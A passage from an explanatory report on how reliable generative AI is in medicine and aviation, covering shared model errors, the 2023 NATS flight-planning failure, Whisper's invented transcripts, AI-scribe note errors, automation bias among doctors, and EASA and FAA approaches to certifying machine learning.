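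These agreement rates can't replace the 60% in the example above, because they leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. Multiple-choice tests also offer few wrong answers, so some agreement happens by chance. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) estimated how much, using 160 questions with ten answers each that all 37 models in its comparison got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the most popular wrong answer to a question should have attracted about 23% of the models. But all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others.

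Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

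A second model can still be useful, because when the two disagree, the user knows that at least one answer is wrong. But the user gets no warning when both models give the same wrong answer. Multiplying the two models' error rates doesn't give the rate of these shared errors, so it has to be measured directly. Showing that it is below a very low limit again requires a long test.

### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

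On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans at NATS, the company that controls en route air traffic over the United Kingdom. The backup failed within seconds for the same reason. The system was ordinary software, not a generative model, but its failure shows that a long clean record proves little and that a backup can share the main system's fault.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, which met all the international rules. A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added further waypoints as usual and passed the plan to the British system, which then had to find the part of the route in UK airspace.

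The program found the point where the flight entered UK airspace and searched for an exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program treated this as corrupt data and shut down to avoid giving controllers false information.

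The backup took over, received the same plan and failed in the same way. About 20 seconds after the plan arrived, both systems were out of action. They had separate power supplies, data feeds and rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The separation protected against a power cut or a broken part, but not against a fault in the program.

Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the same plan was still first in the queue and shut it down again. Automatic processing resumed after about six hours, once the manufacturer worked out how to remove the plan. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million. It caused no reported safety incidents, largely because the program detected an impossible route and stopped. A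 language model with the same task might have supplied a plausible exit point and continued.

The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since September 2018. By the rule of three, 15 million successes show only that fewer than one plan in five million causes a failure. At the average traffic of those years, a rate of one in five million would mean a failure about every 20 months. Five years without this problem therefore did not prove that it would not occur in the next two.

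NATS found that the shutdown required six conditions to coincide, and argued that testing every such combination was not feasible. Its design document described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer missed that step when it wrote the code. A second program written by another team might have included it. NATS uses this approach in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the review that the cost of developing and checking a second program was the main obstacle to using it elsewhere.

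A simpler safeguard would have been to keep the backup from receiving a plan that had just shut down the main system. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this. NATS defended the shutdown, saying the software could not detect whether one plan was faulty or many were.

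## What have small errors done in hospitals, and did reviewers catch them?

Hospitals and clinics use generative models to transcribe speech, draft clinical notes and answer patients' messages, and they usually rely on a doctor to read the result. In Great Britain, software that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device. Fox, Markham and colleagues explain in *One note in three* (2026) that this exemption depends on the clinician's review.

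Researchers have found many serious errors in AI-generated medical text. When one team planted errors in draft messages, most of the doctors who reviewed the drafts did not correct the errors. The studies do not show that generated text has injured a patient, but most could not have shown this because they used actors, research recordings or simulated tasks.

### Sentences nobody spoke

Whisper, a speech recognition program that OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes most speech accurately but sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain injury, and with a control group. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April transcript added an instruction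 to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and its May transcript added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

The invented text usually changed between runs, so the researchers looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses sentences that Whisper invented identically both times. About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or a false statement about someone's health. After one man described how his wife had called the doctor, Whisper added a remark about a handicap.

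Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses contribute to the errors, because on average 41% of an aphasia recording contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% of a control recording. But within each group, the recordings with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest, so pauses are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers caught the errors because they had transcripts made by people. Their study showed that the errors could cause harm, but it did not show that anyone had been harmed, and the recordings were of interviews, not medical consultations. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) later linked the problem to hospitals.

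OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and in December it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Chance cannot explain much of this fall, because Whisper had invented text in 83% of its runs on the same recordings that spring. Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies invented nothing on these recordings, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed.

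In recent tests, Whisper large-v3, a later version, still wrote text for audio without any speech, when the correct transcript is empty. It did so for 40.3% of clips in a 2025 test that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues report a rate of 86.9% on a different collection of clips. They cut that rate to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal numbers while it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

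Newer speech models have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four of them wrote text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own system. Consultations consist mostly of speech, so these figures are not error rates for consultations. But consultations also include pauses, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

Switching to another program may not help either. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so those models can learn its faults. A hospital that compared two such programs might find the same invented sentence in both.

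### Invented and missing facts in clinical notes

An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on this task with transcripts of mock consultations. They produced 25 notes with each of 18 versions of the instructions and workflow. Two doctors compared every sentence of every note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

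The doctors found that 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes had no support in the transcript. They rated 44% of these as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Three in ten of the unsupported sentences were false negations, such as a denial of something the patient had reported. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and the doctors rated 17% of these omissions as major.

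A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but the average note had 29 sentences. If the inventions fell at random,

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35,

so about a third of the notes would contain at least one. Counting only major errors, there was about one invention for every five notes and two omissions for every three.

Small changes in procedure greatly changed the number of errors. One version first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. It produced 25 major inventions in 25 notes, compared with 4 for a version without the extra step, although one might expect that step to improve accuracy. The version with the fewest omissions produced 2 major inventions and no major omissions. With a sample of 25 notes, this shows only that major omissions probably affect fewer than about 11% of notes.

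GPT-4 is now an old model. Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026, on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that survived their checks. The table gives some examples.

| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose |
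| The patient takes ibuprofen | The patient takes nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| A patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer about allergies | The patient is allergic to aspirin |
| The doctor speaks to the patient by telephone | Findings from a physical examination |
| The doctor suggests a thumb splint, then changes to a wrist brace | The patient received the thumb splint |

Each wrong entry looks normal in a clinical note. The false aspirin allergy could be the most dangerous, because a doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

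The scribes also invented names, sexes and dates, though a hospital's records might have supplied the correct ones. Excluding these errors lowers the share of faulty notes to 24.8%. The consultations involved no real patients, so the errors could not harm anyone.

### How strictness changes the error rate

Fox and colleagues used AI models to find the errors. One model listed suspected errors, and 5,898 of them passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. They were told to reject a suspected error if they could defend the note at all, and 618 remained. Many of these were repeats, and one way of grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors.

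The researchers then reviewed a fifth of the notes again, telling one of the models to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of these notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two doctors checked samples of the results. They agreed with 32 of the 33 errors that the strict review had kept, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors in their samples to be genuine. The strict review may therefore have missed many real errors, though doctors may also tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error.

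A hospital can't compare two products by their published error rates unless the same reviewers applied the same standard to both. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### The "basilar ganglia"

In May 2024, Google published a paper about its medical AI model Med-Gemini. In a section on head scans, the model's text mentioned the "basilar ganglia", which do not exist. The basal ganglia are brain structures involved in movement and learning, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem. According to a Verge report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, doctors usually treat a stroke in one very differently from a stroke in the other.

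The neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the error and told Google. By then, more than a year had passed since publication, according to Tangermann, in *Doctors Horrified After Google’s Healthcare AI Makes Up a Body Part*. Google first corrected its blog post about the model without acknowledging the change and later called the error a typo, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164*. Google then added a note, quoted in InsideHook's *Google’s Medical AI Hallucinated a Nonexistent Part of the Brain*, saying that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged.

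Google may be right about both points. An artery has no ganglia, so a specialist would probably guess that the text meant the basal ganglia. If earlier reports contained the same slip, the error was also not aberrant, since people or their transcription software had made it first. The error reached no patient, and a single example can't show how often the model makes such mistakes. It is better evidence of how checking can fail, since everyone at Google who read the paper before publication missed a body part that doesn't exist. A spelling checker would not have helped, because "basilar" is a real word.

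A wrong word is harder to catch when it names something real. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on a treatment that removes blood clots from the brain. Four of the models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%, and the most common hallucination was placing the blood vessel on the wrong side of the body. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether "left" should have been "right".

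### Scans with missing measurements

A reviewer can check a note against a recording, but some outputs have no complete original to check against. For example, an MRI scan is faster if the scanner collects fewer measurements, and a generative model can then fill in the rest of the image using patterns from earlier scans.

A simplified example shows the risk. Suppose that the scanner records only the combined brightness of two neighbouring points, x₁ and x₂, and that

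x₁ + x₂ = 10.

The values 5 and 5 fit this measurement because they add up to 10, but so do 9 and 1. A model trained mostly on scans with even tissue will tend to produce 5 and 5, and may erase a small bright lesion. A model trained on many scans with lesions may produce 9 and 1, adding a lesion the patient does not have. Comparing the finished image with the measurement won't reveal either mistake, because both pairs give the right total. Similarly, the crew of Air Canada Flight 143 could not find their mistake by repeating the calculation with the wrong conversion factor.

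A real scan has far more points and measurements, but the same problem arises whenever there are fewer independent measurements than unknown values. The radiologist sees a sharp image in either case. A longer scan could settle the question, but would take up the time the shorter one was meant to save. This reasoning shows such errors are possible, but not how often they occur or whether they have harmed anyone.

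### Errors planted in drafted messages

Many patients can write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals use language models to draft the replies. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would correct errors in such drafts. They gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they then checked whether the doctors' edits had removed the errors before the replies were "sent".

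Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, so roughly two thirds of the errors got through. With so few doctors, the result is imprecise. If 14 of 20 miss an error, the true share among similar doctors could be from about 48% to 85%. The messages were part of a simulation, so any harm was hypothetical. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because no patient was waiting for the reply, or more careful because researchers were watching.

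*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in hospital pilots seldom used the model's drafts of replies to patients, and nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it. A doctor who edits a draft may still miss its errors, for example by shortening a reply but leaving a wrong dose in it.

Researchers at Dartmouth used 146,000 patient portal conversations to compare AI drafts with doctors' real replies. They concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than writing the reply themselves (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). This gives doctors in a hurry a reason to skip the corrections.

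### Automation bias in diagnosis

Doctors may miss an error because they read too quickly, but a wrong suggestion can also change what they think. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the categories. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the results reported in *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review.

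| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right, % | Correct when the suggestion was wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help from correct ones.

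*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals made diagnoses with and without AI advice. They were much less accurate with wrong advice than with none. Correct advice helped them a great deal, so the average effect of such a system depends on how often it is right.

Neither experiment shows how doctors respond to fluent written advice. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that a randomised trial with a leading language model found significant automation bias in doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong.

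Doctors do not accept everything a model suggests, though. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The doctors must have ignored or misused some good advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations that compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with the notes of doctors who did not. A program could tell the two groups of notes apart little better than chance, so the doctors had probably not copied much from the chatbot. But a test for overall differences could easily miss a few wrong facts, which could be enough to harm a patient.

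The clearest evidence of consequences for patients comes from older, non-generative software. Some machines that record the heart's electrical activity also print a diagnosis. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of cases in which the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

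### Why people miss rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, apparently because they had got used to finding nothing and stopped searching too soon.

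Rare errors can still do less damage in total. In 1,000 pictures, the first group would miss 35 of 500 tools, and the second would miss 3 of 10. Making a generative model more accurate therefore helps, but usually by less than the drop in its error rate, because reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. In the earlier rule for deciding when an output is worth using, the share of errors that checking catches therefore tends to fall as the model improves.

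In the experiment with patient messages, 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) contained errors, which is probably a much higher rate than in a product that a hospital would choose to buy. If people reading text miss more errors when errors are rare, as people searching pictures do with rare targets, doctors in daily practice might miss more than two thirds of the errors.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about people who supervise automatic industrial processes. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the machine does it properly. Bainbridge pointed out that even a motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. Operators also lose their skill when they stop doing the work themselves, and they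 need it most when the machine fails.

Doctors who review notes are in a better position than those operators, because they took part in the consultation and can remember some of it. But that memory fades during a busy day, and a doctor who no longer writes notes may pay less attention to details such as doses. Fox and colleagues report that participants at a workshop held by the British medicines regulator had noticed clinicians checking less as a product proved reliable. Pilots and air traffic controllers have the same difficulty when they supervise automatic systems.

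### One million notes

Suppose that a health service generates one million notes a year, that 1% of them are seriously wrong, and that reviewing doctors miss two thirds of the wrong ones. The number left is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 2/3 ≈ 6,700.

The 1% is an assumption, and the two thirds comes from Biro and colleagues' small experiment on messages. The table shows results for other values. The 48% and 85% are the ends of that experiment's uncertainty range, and the last row shows the result if the scribe becomes ten times more accurate but doctors check less carefully.

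| Notes seriously wrong, % | Share that doctors miss, % | Wrong notes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 4,800 |
| 1 | 67 | 6,700 |
| 1 | 85 | 8,500 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 900 |

Not every remaining error harms someone. A wrongly recorded allergy matters only if another doctor later relies on it, and the patient may correct it first. If one in 100 of the 6,700 errors led to an injury, there would be 67 injuries a year. A hospital with 10,000 notes a year would expect fewer than one injury and might conclude that its review process worked well.

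A second reviewer who also missed two thirds of the errors, independently of the first, would reduce the 6,700 to about 4,400. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because both reviewers would tend to miss the same plausible errors. Adding the second reviewer would also double the cost of review.

### Reviewing with the source, time and a checklist

Doctors can find errors in AI-generated notes when they can check each note against the transcript. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers did this and found nearly 200 invented statements and more than 1,700 omissions. Without the transcripts, they would have had little chance of finding the omissions, because a note doesn't show what was left out.

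This kind of review is slow. The average transcript in that study had 110 sentences, so a reviewer had to read about 139 sentences to check a 29-sentence note. At five seconds per sentence, that would take nearly 12 minutes per note, or about 193,000 hours for a million notes. Few doctors could spend that long on every note, and doing so could easily use up the time the scribe saved.

A checklist lets a reviewer concentrate on the most likely errors. Fox and colleagues searched each note twelve times, and eleven of those searches looked for one known type of error. Based on the results, they advise doctors to check these points before signing:

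- Do the medicines, doses and allergies match what the patient and doctor said?
- Could the physical examination in the note have taken place?
- Did anyone state the patient's name and sex?
- Does the note include the diagnosis that the doctor gave the patient?
- Has the note turned a planned test or prescription into a completed one?

This is sensible advice, but AI models carried out the twelve searches, and the study did not measure how many more errors a doctor finds with the list. Asgari and colleagues did not compare reviewers with and without the transcript either. So the evidence shows that careful review finds many errors, but it does not show how much each aid helps or how many errors remain.

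Doctors also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether suspected errors in notes were real. They scored 0.24 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A clear definition of a serious error might therefore help reviewers as much as extra time does.

In a companion study that Fox and colleagues describe, language models given both the transcript and the note usually recognised notes with added or altered facts, but did little better than chance with notes that had missing facts. The more sensitive of two improved methods caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A hospital could use such a program to find invented facts, but would still need people to look for missing ones.

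### Notes that doctors write themselves

Doctors also make mistakes when they write their own notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. Their AI version with the fewest omissions had 0.12 inventions and 2.2 omissions per note. These figures are hard to compare because they selected that version from 18 after seeing the results, and different reviewers had judged the human notes. Fox and colleagues describe the work as affiliated with a company that sells such products.

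Studies that compared AI-written notes with human-written ones have mostly favoured the human ones. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), clinicians rated handoff notes for patient safety on a scale from 1 to 5. Notes by a language model averaged 4.06, and those by doctors averaged 4.50. In a 2026 comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, thirty raters who did not know whether a person or an AI wrote each note gave eleven AI scribes lower marks than eighteen human note-takers on every measure. That comparison used only five standard cases.

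Fox and colleagues also cite a scribe company's own study, which reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. The company had an interest in the result, and the study's reviewers answered only one yes-or-no question about each note, so any comparison is rough. If doctors checking the AI notes missed two thirds of the faulty ones, about 21% of the notes would still contain a hallucination, nearly the same share as when doctors write the notes themselves. The share would be about 15% if they missed 48%, and about 26% if they missed 85%. Whether patients are better off with an AI scribe could therefore depend on how carefully doctors read its notes.

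## Where do aviation authorities and engineers accept generative AI?

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation directors, the European aviation authority EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool an aviation organisation uses in its own work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Qualification is a formal demonstration that a tool is dependable enough for its task. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. Similar reasoning applies in Great Britain, where AI scribes are not regulated as medical devices because a clinician reviews each note.

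Much depends on whether full verification includes checking for omissions. If an engineer asks a language model which regulations apply to a new part, she can check each regulation it lists by reading it. But to check that the list is complete, she has to search the regulations herself, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The paper also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and the experiments with doctors support that warning.

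Equipment on board an aircraft faces stricter conditions. EASA's draft rules leave generative models for later, and the FAA judges AI projects one at a time. Both authorities are starting with machine learning in systems whose failure would do limited harm.

### Whether EASA's draft rules cover generative models

EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, which EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act. The notice is a draft for public comment and is not binding. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses by 10 September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second notice, planned for 2026 but also unpublished in September, will apply the general framework to particular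 fields of aviation.

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people.

| Level | What the system does | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the system |
| 1 | Helps someone understand a situation or choose an action | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions itself | Oversees the system and can override it |
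| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Steps in when alerted, or has no part |

The 2025 notice covers levels 1 and 2. A cockpit assistant that only displays clearances would be level 1, and one that also entered them into the autopilot could be level 2.

EASA's current proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised machine learning, according to the agency's announcement, reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Supervised systems learn from examples labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised ones look for patterns in unlabelled data. The announcement leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems and generative AI for later. News reports give different impressions of whether generative AI is covered. Aviación al Día put "From Machine Learning to Generative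 AI" in a heading, although the text below it correctly describes generative models as a future extension.

Although language models learn from data, EASA seems to classify them as hybrid AI rather than as machine learning alone. Hybrid AI combines machine learning with reasoning from stored knowledge, and a November 2025 diagram that Waller shows in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* appears to give language models as an example. The notice would still not cover them, because hybrid systems are also on the list of future extensions.

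EASA's concept papers go further than its draft rules. In them, the agency tells manufacturers what it expects to ask for, years before any rule exists. EASA released the proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Its announcement mentions reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 systems, but not generative models. But mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the 239-page document, reports that EASA explicitly includes large language models. It adds that ready-made models may be acceptable if the task is not too critical and the applicant evaluates their performance carefully.

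A blog post is weak evidence of a regulator's position, but this one is consistent with EASA's stated plan to extend the framework. The draft rules therefore don't cover generative models, though the non-binding guidance apparently does. A manufacturer could use that guidance to start a conversation with EASA about a language model, but not to claim approval.

### How critical a task machine learning may have

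EASA does not yet accept even ordinary machine learning for the most critical tasks in European aircraft. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's position that it will at first accept no machine learning in items at levels A or B, where an error could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. EASA also limited the first applications to supervised learning, with all training completed before the system enters service. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they know the process from the applicants' side and have an interest in making it easier.

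Until the rules are ready, EASA handles early applications through special conditions for each project. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first systems to warn pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of the runway, and the next to detect other aircraft. Neither task requires a model that generates text or images.

EASA asks applicants for "learning assurance". Since nobody can trace a requirement to particular numbers inside a network, the applicant has to show that the training was sound. The applicant must document where the data came from, show that they represent the conditions of use, test the model on separate data, and quantify how much worse it might perform on new inputs than in the tests.

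An airline that buys access to a commercial language model would struggle to supply this evidence. The developer chose the training text and usually does not publish it, so the airline cannot show that the text covers its aircraft or excludes outdated procedures.

The operating conditions for generative AI are also hard to define. EASA wants a precise description of them, which mefby calls a substitute for tracing each output to a requirement. For a camera system that finds runways, the description can list distances, weather, lighting and runway types, but there is no comparable list for a model that answers typed questions. A manufacturer could restrict the questions to a menu, but then ordinary software could look up many of the answers.

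According to mefby, EASA's proposed third issue would also lower the required assurance by one level if an AI system demonstrably made operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide, and the most catastrophic failure conditions would not qualify. The idea has some merit, because a rule that counts only the harm from a new warning system will keep out some systems that would save lives. But a generative model's benefits show up in everyday use, while its worst errors may be too rare to appear in a trial, so an early comparison would tend to favour the model.

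### The FAA's case-by-case approach

As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains principles rather than detailed certification rules. Applicants use the existing safety process wherever it works. Where it does not, the FAA agrees with them on a way to show compliance and records the agreement in an issue paper. The FAA favours starting with less critical functions and with lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design the system.

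One such project is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests the best cruising altitude to pilots. Collins chose this function because it could do little harm. The function is rated level D, for minor failure conditions, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The company described the network, its training data and its operating conditions, and supplied test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how the network could meet the requirements.

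This network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed too much computing power. Engineers can presumably still run that algorithm on the ground and compare its answers with the network's for as many flights as they like. There is no such reference for a language model's explanation of a fault message, so someone has to judge each explanation, and experts may disagree.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed characteristics that applicants should measure in a trained model, including its expected error, how much the output changes after a small change in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. A network with a few numerical inputs, such as weight, temperature and wind, can meet such requirements. Language models are too sensitive to small changes in the input, as the tests with reworded requests showed. Covering all valid inputs may be impossible for free text,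 since nobody can collect examples of everything a pilot might type.

### A joint standard for machine learning

Both authorities would like to rely on a common standard, as they do with DO-178C for conventional software. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides from the same month, gave a target publication date of June 2026.

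The first edition applies only to levels C and D, for major and minor failure conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. EUROCAE also planned a separate report, with a target date of June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning in the later training of language models, so this gap also affects those models.

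EASA was concerned about getting the draft in time for its own rules. The FAA objected that the draft overemphasized how developers build a model and underemphasized the model that ends up on the aircraft. Two teams could follow the same process with the same data and still get networks that fail on different inputs, because training usually starts from random numbers. Evidence about the process would be equally good for both networks, so only tests of the finished networks could distinguish them.

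### From manuals to flight controls

Engineers propose using language models for tasks ranging from office work to flying. The table orders these tasks by how close they come to controlling the aircraft.

| Use | Possible error | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching manuals and regulations | A limit that applies to another version of the aircraft | Opening the cited page |
| Analysing incident reports | A count that leaves out some accidents | A second search by another method |
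| Drafting hazard scenarios | A missing hazard | A separate analysis by engineers |
| Advising pilots or controllers | An altitude of 10,000 feet instead of 11,000 | The people who heard the radio message |
| Flying | A descent towards high ground | An automatic limit, or a pilot with seconds to react |

The first three uses leave time for a check, which makes them easier to accept under EASA's policy on tools. But a mistake made on the ground can still lead to an accident, as the wrong conversion factor did on Flight 143. If engineers overlook a hazard while designing an aircraft, nobody builds a defence against it, and the omission affects every aircraft of that type.

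Companies are working mainly on uses at the safer end of the table and on tools that advise crews. Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026 that will first target documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026). In September, EASA presented the ten finalists of an AI competition that had drawn 50 entries. Among them, Ryan mentions a tool for analysing safety reports, another that helps engineers with certification, and FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews compare options. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot makes the decisions. Conference visitors voted for the winners, so being a finalist does not mean that a tool has been approved.

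Researchers are testing similar uses. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) describes an assistant to help drone operators find and apply the rules. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses reports from a NASA incident database to draft descriptions of what could go wrong. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) applies language models to traffic at airports without a control tower.

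### A search system for accident records

Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in the Skies*, describe a system from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that answers questions about past accidents. They built a knowledge graph from 68,681 US National Transportation Safety Board records covering January 1990 to November 2025. A knowledge graph is a database of linked items, in which an accident might be linked to an aircraft and the aircraft to its manufacturer.

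When a user types a question, a language model translates it into the database's query language. The database finds the matching records, and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer should therefore come from the records rather than from what the model learned in training. The team used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are both old models now.

In one example from the paper, a user asked about Boeing flights at Los Angeles airport. The query returned two accidents involving United Airlines, without the airport or the manufacturer, and the system cautiously replied that it could not answer from this information. A model working from memory might have invented a list. The user still got no answer, though, because the model had not received the right details.

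Iyengar and colleagues report better accuracy and traceability than with a language model alone. They tested how well the graph matched the structure of the original data, whether the model wrote valid queries, and whether the answers followed from the retrieved records. A system could pass all of these tests and still be wrong, because a valid query can retrieve the wrong records.

The database makes this likely because the same aircraft type can appear as "B737-800", "737-800" and "Boeing 737-800". The system calculates how similar two names are and flags likely matches, but someone has to merge them by hand. Little merging seems to have taken place, since the graph contains 205,922 items and 137,241 links, almost exactly three items and two links per accident. If thousands of accidents shared one entry for Boeing, there should be far fewer items.

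Suppose the records contain 100 accidents with this aircraft type, 50 under the full name and the rest under the two shorter names. A query for the full name would return only 50, half the correct count. An analyst who opened every cited record would find nothing wrong, because each would describe a real accident with a traceable source.

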